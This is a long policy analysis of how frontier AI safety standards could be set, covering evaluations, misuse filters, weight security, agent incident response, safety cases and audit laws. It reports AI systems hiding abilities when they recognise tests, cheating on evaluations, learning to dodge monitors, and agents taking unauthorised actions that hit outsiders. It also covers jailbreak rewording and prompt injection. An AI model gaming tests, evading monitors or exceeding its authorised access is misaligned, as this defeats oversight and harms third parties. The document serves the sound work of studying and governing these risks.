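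A standard that counted only finished work would probably miss the help that AI gave people in this trial. People with AI did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier. The standard would also have to define "finished". After the trial, but before learning who was in which group, the researchers lowered the passing mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level, citing constraints in the experiment.

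The trial may underestimate what a skilled user could get from the same models. For example, 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

The models are also out of date. Participants began with systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and got GPT-5 only in the last weeks. The results came out in February 2026, about six months after the trial ended, and no trial of this size with 2026 models appears to have been published. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst-case estimate. A developer that releases a new model every few months can't wait for a trial like this each time, so it will usually have to rely on exam-style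 tests. The models in the trial had outperformed experts on some of those tests, yet they gave beginners no clear advantage in finishing the work.

### When the model recognises the test

In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run their pollution controls fully only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Some AI models can also recognise a test and may behave differently when they do, even though nobody programmed them to do so.

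This weakens a reassuring result much more than a worrying one. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. The test detects the ability 95% of the time, and a model without the ability always fails. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability falls to about 2%. Now suppose that a capable model would recognise the test and hide its ability half the time. The test would then miss 52.5% of capable models, and the calculation becomes:

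Chance of the ability after a failed test = (0.30 × 0.525) ÷ (0.30 × 0.525 + 0.70) ≈ 18%

Failing the same test leaves about nine times as much doubt about whether the model has the ability. Passing would still be strong evidence that it does, unless the model cheated, because a model can hide an ability more easily than it can fake one.

The problem is even worse for tests of how a model tends to behave. OpenAI built one after the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model facing a very difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra may be better behaved, or it may have recognised the test, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

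Evaluators can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises a test. But NAAIMES warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and that measuring this is still an open research problem. METR saw Sol reasoning about the test environment. METR found Sol's obvious misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. Ruling that out would require deep access to the company's internal systems, which normal pre-release testing doesn't provide.

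### When testers can't rule out the danger

Most evaluations end without a clear answer. According to Casper and Mindermann, several developers report that their tests no longer rule out a high risk of help with biological weapons, and some say the same about cyberattacks. The models do too well on the available tests for developers to be confident that they are safe, but the developers haven't shown that they are dangerous.

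A standard therefore has to say who bears the burden of proof. It could treat a model as dangerous only if tests show that it is, or treat it as dangerous unless tests show that it isn't. If the threshold is a doubling of success, these rules lead to opposite conclusions from the biology trial, because the trial neither demonstrated a doubling nor excluded one. It did exclude a tripling, since the upper end of its 95% range is 2.62. A committee could write the second rule as a requirement that the whole 95% range lie below the threshold before a developer treats a model as safe.

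Developers have sometimes added stronger safeguards when they couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a danger threshold. This makes sense when missing a real danger would do far more harm than adding unnecessary safeguards. But it treats a model that testers only suspect is dangerous the same as one they know is dangerous. It also gives the developer less reason to pay for a better test, because the safeguards are already in place. And caution becomes much more expensive at the highest thresholds, where a company may have to stop development, not just add a filter.

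### What the government institutes have agreed

In February 2026, the network set out its members' points of agreement in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which coordinates the network this year. China is not a member.

NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes a preliminary consensus among the network's members. They agreed that evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and check the results for errors. Evaluators should also choose between testing a model at its best and testing it in normal use, state the uncertainty, and describe each test separately. Reports should be clear to non-specialists, and testing should consider different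 languages and cultures.

The members left five questions open:

- whether evaluations should use a *risk model*, an account of how the ability could lead to real harm;
- what to test first when money and time are short;
- which methods and results to keep secret;
- how flexible a template for reports should be;
- how to test a whole product, including its tools and filters, and not just the model inside it.

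The question about risk models matters most for a frontier standard, because a company needs a risk model to compare a test result with a limit on risk. Some members had a reason to leave the question open, since evaluators also run tests that have nothing to do with danger.

The AI Security Institute reported that, by July, individual members had published their own answers to some of the other questions. Canada's institute recommends openness about methods but would withhold weapons data and successful ways of getting around safeguards. France's institute recommends starting with the decision the test will inform, and first running tests that need few resources to see whether a more demanding one is worthwhile. The network as a whole has not yet adopted these positions.

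The network's July guidance is more detailed, but it covers only automated tests, in which software or another model marks the answers. It leaves out uplift trials, tests of how models tend to behave, and the interpretation of results, and it refers readers elsewhere for most of the problems specific to AI agents. Neither METR's test of Sol nor the biology trial falls fully within its scope. The guidance tells evaluators to look for cheating but doesn't say how to score it, so two laboratories could follow it and still report 11.3 hours and 270 hours for the same model. Agents are the network's next priority, but researchers at a workshop hosted by Brookings and two universities found that there is no shared definition of an AI agent.

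### NIST's evaluation guidance

The network built its guidance on a January 2026 NIST draft on the same kind of automated test, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". The comment period closed on 31 March, and the network was still citing the draft in July.

NIST has also published a report on the statistics of test scores. A model's score on one set of questions differs from how well it would do on similar questions outside the test. Using 22 models and three benchmarks, NIST showed how a statistical model can estimate this broader performance and its uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods. This could give Scale's 67% a defensible margin of error, but the figure would still measure performance on chemistry questions, not weapons capability.

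Other NIST work is more general. In August, NIST released a draft method for designing evaluations, which helps organisations build their own assessments instead of relying on a common test, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). That may suit a hospital choosing software, but a frontier standard needs results that people can compare across companies. The testing document in NIST's zero drafts project, which is meant to become a consensus standard, will provide a general framework rather than focus on specific methods.

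The newest and most relevant document is a draft on measuring uplift, which CAISSI opened for comment on 24 November and NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a recent executive order tells federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov. The draft addresses a gap in the network's guidance, but it will be voluntary.

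### Whether measurement standards can come first

Measurement looks like the easiest part of a frontier standard to agree on. ISO and IEC, as cited in *Reality Check* (2025), define quantitative measurement as assigning a number or category to something to describe one of its attributes. People can do this without agreeing on what number is acceptable, so a developer and its harshest critic could both accept a method for measuring uplift while disagreeing about how much uplift to allow.

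Some evidence suggests that this works. The network's members met in San Diego in December 2025 and had finished their guidance by July, far faster than a 36-month formal project. The industry wants common methods too. The Frontier Model Forum asked NIST to write separate guidance on testing advanced general-purpose models and to submit it to SC 42, the international AI committee. Even without a limit, common methods would be useful because regulators and customers could compare companies' results.

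But the network moved quickly partly because it left out the hardest subjects. Some choices about measurement are also choices about safety. If a technical committee decides that cheating counts as failure, it has also decided that Sol falls below a 40-hour threshold. A committee that prefers tests a computer can mark may end up with a standard for what is easy to measure. NAAIMES gives a similar warning about automated scoring.

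A better test can also reopen the argument about where to set the limit. After the Volkswagen scandal, the EU began testing cars on the road as well as in the laboratory. Many diesel cars would have failed, so from 2017 regulators let new models emit up to 2.1 times the existing limit for nitrogen oxides in the road test. AI developers could ask for a similar allowance if a new test made their models look more dangerous.

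A committee could reduce this problem by requiring evaluators to publish results under more than one rule, as METR and ARC Prize did. Whoever set the limit would then see how much the results depended on the rule. If a model stayed below the limit under every reasonable rule, the committee wouldn't need to decide which rule was best.

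## Specifying safeguards and showing that they are enough

If tests show that a model is dangerous, or can't show that it's safe, the developer has to add protections, and a standard has to specify how strong they must be. The protections deal with three problems: people who use the model to cause harm, thieves who copy its weights, and AI agents that go beyond their instructions. Government agencies and researchers have published detailed advice on all three, but they mostly recommend measures without stating how well each one must work. The EU's code of practice has the same gap, since the passages of it quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) require "appropriate" safety mitigations and "adequate" cybersecurity.

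### Preventing misuse

Developers rely mainly on three safeguards against misuse. *Refusal training* teaches the model to turn down dangerous requests. *Detection* uses separate software, often a smaller AI model, to scan requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. *Vetted access* reserves the most dangerous abilities for users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked.

The most detailed US government text on these safeguards is NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft known as AI 800-1. Its seven objectives are to identify how people could misuse the model, plan how to manage the risk, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, add safeguards before release, watch for misuse afterwards, and disclose how the company manages the risk.

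NIST admits that safeguards are often "brittle". For example, a model trained to refuse a request will often comply if someone rewords it. NIST therefore advises developers to get evidence that a safeguard works before relying on it, for instance by hiring a red team to attack it. The team should know at least as much about the model as a real attacker would. If the team has less time or money than an attacker, the developer should compensate by giving it extra access or an easier task.

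A committee could turn this advice into a requirement with numbers. For example, it could give five experts 200 hours each and the same access as a paying customer, and require that they get useful answers to no more than 5% of a secret set of dangerous questions. It could also require the system to answer at least 99% of a matching set of legitimate scientific questions. (These figures are invented.)

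The second requirement matters because serious attackers are rare. Suppose a model has ten million conversations in a day, 100 of them real attempts at weapons work. A filter that catches 95 of the 100 and wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless conversations will flag about 10,095 conversations, fewer than 1% of them dangerous. NIST suggests scanning with cheap automated tools first and having people check the results. At five minutes per conversation, checking the flagged conversations would take about 105 full-time reviewers, who would spend nearly all their time reading innocent people's messages.

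Vetted access reduces this problem by letting approved scientists work with fewer filters, but it is hard to decide who qualifies. A university laboratory can easily prove what it does, while an independent researcher or a small foreign company may struggle to. A developer that approves its own customers also has a commercial reason to be lenient.

AI 800-1 can't serve as a standard in its current form because NIST phrased many of its recommendations as things to "consider" and lets organisations meet the objectives "in a manner they deem appropriate". The draft has also stalled. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* announced the second version on 15 January 2025, after more than 70 experts had commented on the first. Five days later, President Trump revoked the executive order under which NIST had written the draft. Comments closed that March.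 Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists no later steps, and no final version appears to exist as of early December 2026.

Industry groups supported the project but wanted changes. The Frontier Model Forum (2024), commenting on the first version, asked NIST to endorse the marginal risk approach explicitly, explain which outside expertise was relevant, and distinguish models from finished systems. It also wanted a clearer warning that publishing full details of safety tests could help attackers, and suggested releasing some test questions while hiding others. SIIA, a software trade association, asked NIST to label practices "aspirational" where it had no technical guidance on them.

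NIST made the marginal risk approach explicit in the second version. The Forum's distinction between models and systems may be more useful to a committee. A developer can put strong filters around a model on its own website and then sell access to another company that uses weaker ones. A requirement that covered only the developer's website would miss the other company's product, so the standard would have to apply to every product that gives people access to the model.

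### Protecting model weights from theft

A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters and train away its refusals. If a model's safety depends on keeping its weights secret, NIST therefore advises companies to develop it only when they have sufficiently reduced the risk of theft. If they learn that the risk has risen, they should adjust or halt development until the risk is under control.

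The protection a company needs depends on who might try to steal its model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels, each matched to a stronger type of attacker than the last.

| Security level | Attackers the developer should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
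| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state agencies |

These levels are the closest thing to a graded standard for any frontier AI safeguard. The report covers 38 ways to attack a developer, estimates which attackers could carry out each one, and recommends security measures for each level. However, Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, describes these benchmarks as preliminary in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. A team has since started to turn the top level into a full specification and published a first revision as *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026).

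A committee could use the levels to write a requirement such as "reach level 3 before training a model that could help amateurs make a biological weapon, and level 4 before training one that could help experts". But the levels only describe what it takes to stop each type of attacker, so the committee would still have to decide which attackers a developer must be able to stop. For this reason, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which adapts the scheme to research secrets, calls its version "conditional rather than prescriptive".

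Developers have not agreed on a common security level, partly because their models differ. Google DeepMind's framework recommends roughly level 2 to level 4, depending on what the model can do. Other companies describe their security in their own terms, which makes comparison difficult.

Another reason is that strong security slows research, because it limits how many employees can work with the weights and how easily they can move data. If only one company adopted level 5, it would fall behind competitors at level 3. The SL5 team accepts that this matters and wants its requirements to preserve as much productivity as possible.

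Many developers also lack full control of the buildings where their models run. A NIST draft on AI data centres treats security as a responsibility shared by the data centre's operator, its tenants and the model's owner, according to Mondaq. A developer that rents computing power can't reach a high level of security unless the data centre's operator does too.

Finally, it is hard to verify that a company has reached the higher levels. If a company has never detected a theft by a foreign state, its defences may be excellent, the state may not have tried, or the state may have succeeded unnoticed. Penetration tests, in which hired hackers attack the company, can reveal weaknesses, but few hired hackers have the resources of an intelligence agency.

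*Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) estimates that frontier companies are at about level 3, though this is one analysis rather than an audit. The paper also describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release. The group apparently used the model without copying its weights, so a standard that protected only the weights would not cover this kind of access.

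### Agents that act outside their instructions

About 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, according to METR's investigation. Between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 unauthorised actions by agents in training or testing, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* Its author, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, puts the true number at over 80, though a security vendor has an interest in a high count.

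About half of the incidents affected outsiders. Agents reached the Australian government's Medicare portal and US State Department forms, and 15 computer systems installed a malicious software package. Anthropic mainly blamed operational failures for its own incidents. For example, a misunderstanding with a testing partner led it to connect test machines to the live internet while telling the models they were in an offline simulation.

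On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for such incidents. The work began before the summer. According to ExecutiveGov, the White House called for better AI incident response in 2025, and NIST held a workshop on it in May. The Hugging Face breach and the disclosures that followed probably made the work more urgent.

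The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the practices particularly concern unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. They may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's limits on its task or the operator's ability to oversee it. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but didn't. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, which targets a computer system, a control incident originates with the AI system.

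The word "uninstructed" excludes some harmful events. If an agent sends a company's files to a stranger on its own initiative, the event is a control incident. If it sends them because an attacker hid instructions in a web page it was reading, the agencies treat the action as instructed, even though the company never asked for it. Ordinary cybersecurity guidance may still cover the attack. The company loses its files in both cases, but the distinction helps investigators tell a misbehaving model from a manipulated one.

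The practices have five stages. They appear to set almost no numerical limits, so each operator has to choose its own.

| Stage | Main advice | Left to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Give agents only the access their task needs, restrict their network connections, and rehearse the response to an incident | How much risk senior leaders may accept before starting |
| Detect | Monitor the model, the software around it, the computers and the network, and test the monitors | What share of violations the monitors must catch |
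| Respond | Shut down the agents involved, pause similar ones and preserve evidence | How quickly to shut them down |
| Recover | Confirm that the controls work, and that stronger ones would have caught the incident, before restarting | How many successful checks are enough |
| Report | Tell affected parties, the government and, where appropriate, the public | How soon to report, where no law sets a deadline |

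Some of the advice is specific to AI. According to the National Law Review, operators should expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the controls. They should also avoid teaching the model the wrong lesson after an incident during training. If a developer penalises a model only when a monitor catches it, the model may learn to avoid the monitor and continue the behaviour.

The missing deadlines matter because companies have been slow to notice and report incidents. TechRadar reports that a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach, and that Google took about four months to confirm one from May. A committee could require monitors that catch 99% of deliberately planted violations, automatic shutdown within a minute, and notice to victims within 72 hours of discovery,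 though these limits are also invented. The 72-hour rule alone wouldn't have helped in Philadelphia, because it would have applied only once the company discovered the incident.

The article also criticises the practices for overlooking the victims, none of whom were training or testing an agent when it affected them. The three agencies do advise operators to notify affected parties and share records with them. But an outside organisation also needs its own records of what an agent did on its systems, so it doesn't have to rely on the developer's account.

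Frances Green, a lawyer on a task force of NIST's AI consortium, writes in the National Law Review that she expects the practices to become a benchmark for whether a company designed and deployed AI reasonably. The practices would give a court useful questions to ask, but no figures for judging the answers.

MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to revise its main incident-response guide, possibly with a separate part on AI misuse and malfunction, and to examine what records AI systems should keep. According to the newsletter TinyFish, six cybersecurity agencies from five countries advise organisations to assume, until such work matures, that AI agents may behave unexpectedly.

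### How much testing shows that a safeguard works

Suppose a committee requires a filter to fail on fewer than one in 10,000 dangerous requests. The developer runs *n* tests and the filter passes them all. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of a perfect result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

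(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The developer therefore needs about 30,000 tests without a failure to show that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. If a single failure occurs, the developer needs considerably more tests.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 93 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |
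| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 47,400 |

Software can run 30,000 simple test questions fairly cheaply. If each test were a one-hour conversation with a human expert, 30,000 tests would take one expert about 15 years of full-time work.

Even a perfect result would apply only to requests like the ones in the test. Attackers look for requests that will get through rather than choosing them at random. If only one wording in 10,000 gets past the filter, someone who finds it can use it every time and share it with others. The filter's failure rate for these people is close to 100%, even though the developer's test result was accurate.

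Attackers can also try again. If a filter fails 5% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 14 attempts has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer closes the account after three blocked requests, the chance falls to about 14%, unless the attacker opens new accounts. A standard that requires filters therefore also needs a rule on how quickly developers act against people who keep trying.

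A red team imitates an attacker better because it also looks for weak points, but the same formula limits what it can prove. If a team searches for 1,000 hours and finds no way past the safeguards, similar attackers might still find up to three ways per 1,000 hours. If outsiders spend 100,000 hours attacking the released model, they could find up to 300. The developer's red team may also be less skilled than the best outside attackers.

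Layered safeguards help less than they seem to if they share a weakness. If refusal training fails on 10% of harmful requests and a filter misses 10%, only 1% get past both when the failures are independent, but up to 10% can get through when the same wording defeats both.

If an agent can recognise a test, even thousands of clean trials may reveal little about how it behaves in real work.

NIST recommends a margin of safety, partly because attackers keep learning after release. The margin should be larger for severe or uncertain risks, but NIST doesn't say how large.

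### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use, whereas a checklist records whether the developer has each safeguard. The developer starts with a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. British regulators have long required safety cases from nuclear plants, and extended the requirement to offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988.

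In the earlier example, a model would add 0.02 successful biological attacks a year without safeguards, and the limit is 0.001. The main claim would be that safeguards keep the model within the limit. The developer would have to account for every important way the safeguards could fail. The figures below are invented and assume that anyone who stole the model would immediately give it to everyone planning an attack.

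| How the safeguards could fail | Developer's estimate | Added attacks per year |
|---|---|---|
| The filter misses a request | 2% of attempts | 0.0004 |
| Someone publishes a way past the filter | 4 days a year before repair | 0.0002 |
| Someone steals the weights | 1% chance a year | 0.0002 |
| Total | | 0.0008 |

This total is within the limit. But if the chance of theft were 5% instead of 1%, theft alone would add 0.001 attacks a year, which is the whole limit. Scoring the filter and the company's security separately on a checklist would probably not show this connection.

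The evidence behind the three estimates also varies in quality. About 150 tests without a failure would support the 2% figure, at least for requests like those tested. Records of past repairs could support the four-day estimate. The 1% chance of theft would rest almost entirely on expert judgement, so a reviewer should question it first.

A decision that safeguards are enough can depend heavily on the developer's own judgement, as OpenAI's did in September 2026. After rating Astra Critical for cyberattacks, the company released it with safeguards and limited its full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. An outsider with a checklist could confirm that the refusals, monitoring and restricted access existed, but to judge whether they were enough, the outsider would also need OpenAI's argument and evidence, and a limit that OpenAI hadn't chosen for itself.

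The main advantage of safety cases is flexibility. A developer can use a new safeguard as soon as it can show that it works, without waiting for a committee to update a list. A company with excellent security and a weaker filter can make a different argument from a company with the opposite strengths. The argument also has to fit the model's use, so the developer would need to revise it before giving a chatbot access to laboratory equipment.

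This flexibility makes companies harder to compare. Two developers could break the problem down differently, use different tests and both conclude that their models are safe. A regulator might need months to work out which argument was better, and few people have the expertise. Each developer also writes its own case, usually after deciding it wants to release the model.

A safety case can miss the hazards it is meant to identify. In 2006 a British military Nimrod patrol plane caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had been completed the year before. In his official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found the case full of errors and said that the people involved had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for so long. They had treated the case as paperwork and missed the hazard that probably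 caused the fire.

A standard could keep most of the flexibility without giving up comparability. It could fix the main claim, the limit on risk, and the list of failures that every developer must consider. It could also require a few common tests, reported in the same way. Developers would then choose their own safeguards and explain why they were enough. NIST's AI 800-1 already takes a similar approach, suggesting that organisations that replace a recommended practice document why the alternative works at least as well.

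Safety cases are most useful where the right protection depends on the model, as with filters for biological questions. A plain requirement works better for access logs and a way to shut down agents. These are inexpensive, easy to check and useful in almost any system, so there is little reason to let a company argue about whether it needs them.

### Open-weight models

Most of these safeguards work only while the developer controls the model. NTIA, a US government agency that advises on communications policy, notes that releasing a model's weights openly limits the developer's ability to monitor misuse. The developer also can't close accounts or check who is using the model. Users can remove refusal training, and protection against theft is pointless when anyone can download the weights.

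Developers have fewer options for models like these. They can filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, try to make the model forget it afterward, or use training methods that make refusals harder to remove. NIST lists all three. Further training may undo them too.

A standard could handle this by applying the same limit on harm to every model but requiring different evidence for open-weight models. The developer of an open-weight model would test it after a skilled team had spent a fixed budget trying to remove its protections. In the worked example, an open model with no lasting protections would add 0.02 attacks a year, 20 times the limit, so the developer couldn't release the weights. The developer would need a less dangerous model or protections that survived the test.

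A developer shouldn't get credit for a removable safeguard. Supporters of open models could object that this rule would apply almost entirely to those models, which have real benefits. Outside researchers can study an open model closely, and hospitals can run one without sending patient data to another company. Those benefits should count, as should what attackers can already get from other models, but neither makes a removable safeguard more effective.

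NIST suggests that developers first offer a model through their own service and make the weights public later, once they have seen how people use it. This gives them a chance to find unexpected dangers while they can still withdraw the model. But a year without serious misuse wouldn't show that the weights were safe to release, because the hosted version had filters and account checks that a downloaded copy would lack.

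## Auditing and legislating before the standard is written

Lawmakers have started to require outside checks on frontier developers before a technical standard exists. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, a bill in Congress would license private verifiers, and six companies have agreed with the White House to hire auditors by the end of December 2026. Auditors need criteria to judge a company against. Nobody has agreed on those criteria for frontier safety, so most of these measures leave the choice to the developer or the auditor.

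### What an auditor needs

An auditor checking a developer's protections against biological weapons misuse needs criteria for judging them, access to the evidence, independence from the developer, and enough expertise to interpret the evidence.

Under international rules, accountants doing this kind of audit should turn down a job that has no suitable criteria. The criteria have to be neutral, complete and clear enough for different auditors to reach similar conclusions. A promise to test every model before any customer uses it is probably clear enough, but OpenAI's promise of safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe risk is not, because two competent auditors could examine the same safeguards and disagree about whether they are sufficient.

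*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors examine the model's internals, the training process, governance records and the company's use of computing power, and interview staff. A company could show its most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on its own premises.

An auditor's independence depends heavily on who chooses and pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues ran an experiment there from 2009 to 2011. For about half of the factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and re-measured some of the emissions. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories polluted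 less. The re-checks worked because the law set a numerical limit that inspectors could measure emissions against, and frontier AI has no equivalent limit.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, use standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and observe a waiting period when staff move between developers and audit firms. They don't propose assigning auditors at random, but they do call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

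Expertise is scarce because one audit may require people who can test models, probe computer security and assess how a company makes decisions. Smaller audit organisations could subcontract some of this work or form consortia.

### Checking promises and judging them

An audit can check whether a company followed its own framework or whether the framework is good enough. The two developers discussed earlier, whose limits on help with biological weapons were two and thirty percentage points, would both pass a compliance audit if they stayed within their own limits. An auditor judging adequacy would have to decide whether thirty points is too many, and can't determine that from the developer's framework.

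Compliance audits can also reward vague promises. Suppose one company promises 200 hours of testing by outside biologists before each release and delivers 180, so its auditor has to report a deviation. Another company promises "appropriate expert testing", delivers 20 hours and passes. If customers and journalists pay attention to the results, the first company has a good reason to make its promise vaguer.

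The promises also change so often that an auditor covering 2026 would have had to check Anthropic against several sets of commitments.

Compliance audits are still worth having, because an auditor with access to the records is much more likely than a journalist or a state official to notice a broken promise.

### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference. The levels range from a time-limited audit of a single system to continuous verification that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

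| Level | What the auditor examines | How far the auditor relies on the company | Can auditors do it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly a particular system, over a limited period | Heavily | Yes, this is the best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and risks across the whole company | Less | It is a near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Less again | Not yet |
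| AAL-4 | The same, continuously | Little enough to rule out significant deception | Not yet |

For example, an auditor at the lowest level might test a biological weapons filter on a copy of the model that the developer supplied. At the second level, the auditor might also look at how employees use an unreleased model that has no filter. An auditor at the highest level could confirm that the copy it tested was no safer than the one customers use.

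The level describes how confident the auditor is, so a developer with poor safeguards could receive an AAL-2 report that says they are poor. The levels also don't supply criteria for judging safeguards. A very thorough audit against a weak framework would provide strong evidence that the company follows the framework, but wouldn't show that its safeguards are adequate.

Most outside assessments today fall short of even the second level. Brundage and colleagues find that they rely mainly on public information and products. Readers often can't tell exactly how the assessors ran a test, whether the result applies beyond that test, or whether anyone softened or withheld unfavorable findings. When developers give deeper access, they usually do so under private contracts and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. For example, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had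 to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Findings can also become misleading within days or weeks, because developers constantly adjust their models and the surrounding software. A yearly audit on its own would therefore miss a lot. Brundage and colleagues want each report to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. Governance might need a thorough review only periodically, while software could monitor a model's behaviour continuously.

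They also propose a body to supervise the auditors, similar to the one Congress created for accounting firms in 2002 after the collapse of the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. The government would have final approval of the body's standards. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that already assess models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have some stake in how the field develops.

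### The laws in Illinois and California

Illinois became the first state to require outside audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the act goes significantly further than California's and New York's laws by requiring large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. According to LegiScan's summary, *IL SB0315* (2026), a developer's framework must cover internal use of its models as well as public releases, and the act regulates auditors' access and the publication of their results.

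The developer writes the framework, so it also writes most of the audit criteria. Passing the audit appears to bring no formal legal protection, although a developer could show the report to a jury as evidence of care.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have effectively created a national compliance standard, because developers will operate in all of them. This is true of the paperwork, since a developer can use one framework in all three states, but the limit that framework sets on help with weapons could still be fifteen times a competitor's. The framework and audit duties in Illinois also don't begin until 1 January 2028.

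California's SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, is voluntary. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates *independent verification organisations* (IVOs), private auditors that the state recognises as competent to assess AI risks. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how to choose them. It must consider existing standards and hold working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Each applicant, rather than the state, proposes the tests and methods it will use to assess developers.

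Under SB 813, no developer has to hire a verifier. If a developer hires one and is later sued, having undergone an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. SB 1047 used almost the same words about a developer's own safety protocol. The wording in SB 813 applies to audits performed under a standard "identified under this chapter". If the agency identified the national standard that INCITS is developing, for example, that standard could gain influence in Californian courts without another vote by the legislature.

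Earlier versions of the bill were much stronger. Under the April 2025 version, certification of an AI model created a presumption that its developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to rebut, as the versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes this protection as "civil immunity" for harm from a certified model. A later version would have set up a commission to write standards for AI auditors, including a "minimum compliance standard", according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Legislators removed both the legal protection and the commission before the governor signed the bill.

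A presumption of reasonable care is hard to defend when private certifiers choose their own tests, and a standards commission would have given it a firmer basis. An earlier version of SB 813 would have taken effect only if California also enacted AB 1405, a bill on enrolling AI auditors with the state. The signed text drops this condition.

### The federal bills

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to be audited every six months by licensed organisations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). CAISI, the government's testing centre, would have issued the licences. The draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the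 centre, up from $15 million, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* from Trahan's office.

The sponsors then broke the draft up. Its safety provisions went into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July, as Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports. This bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), provides for both kinds of audit:

- A *large* developer has spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million over three years. It would hire an auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own framework.
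- A *very large* developer has spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion over the same period. It would also hire a licensed IVO to judge whether its framework and safeguards were adequate, with a report at least every six months.

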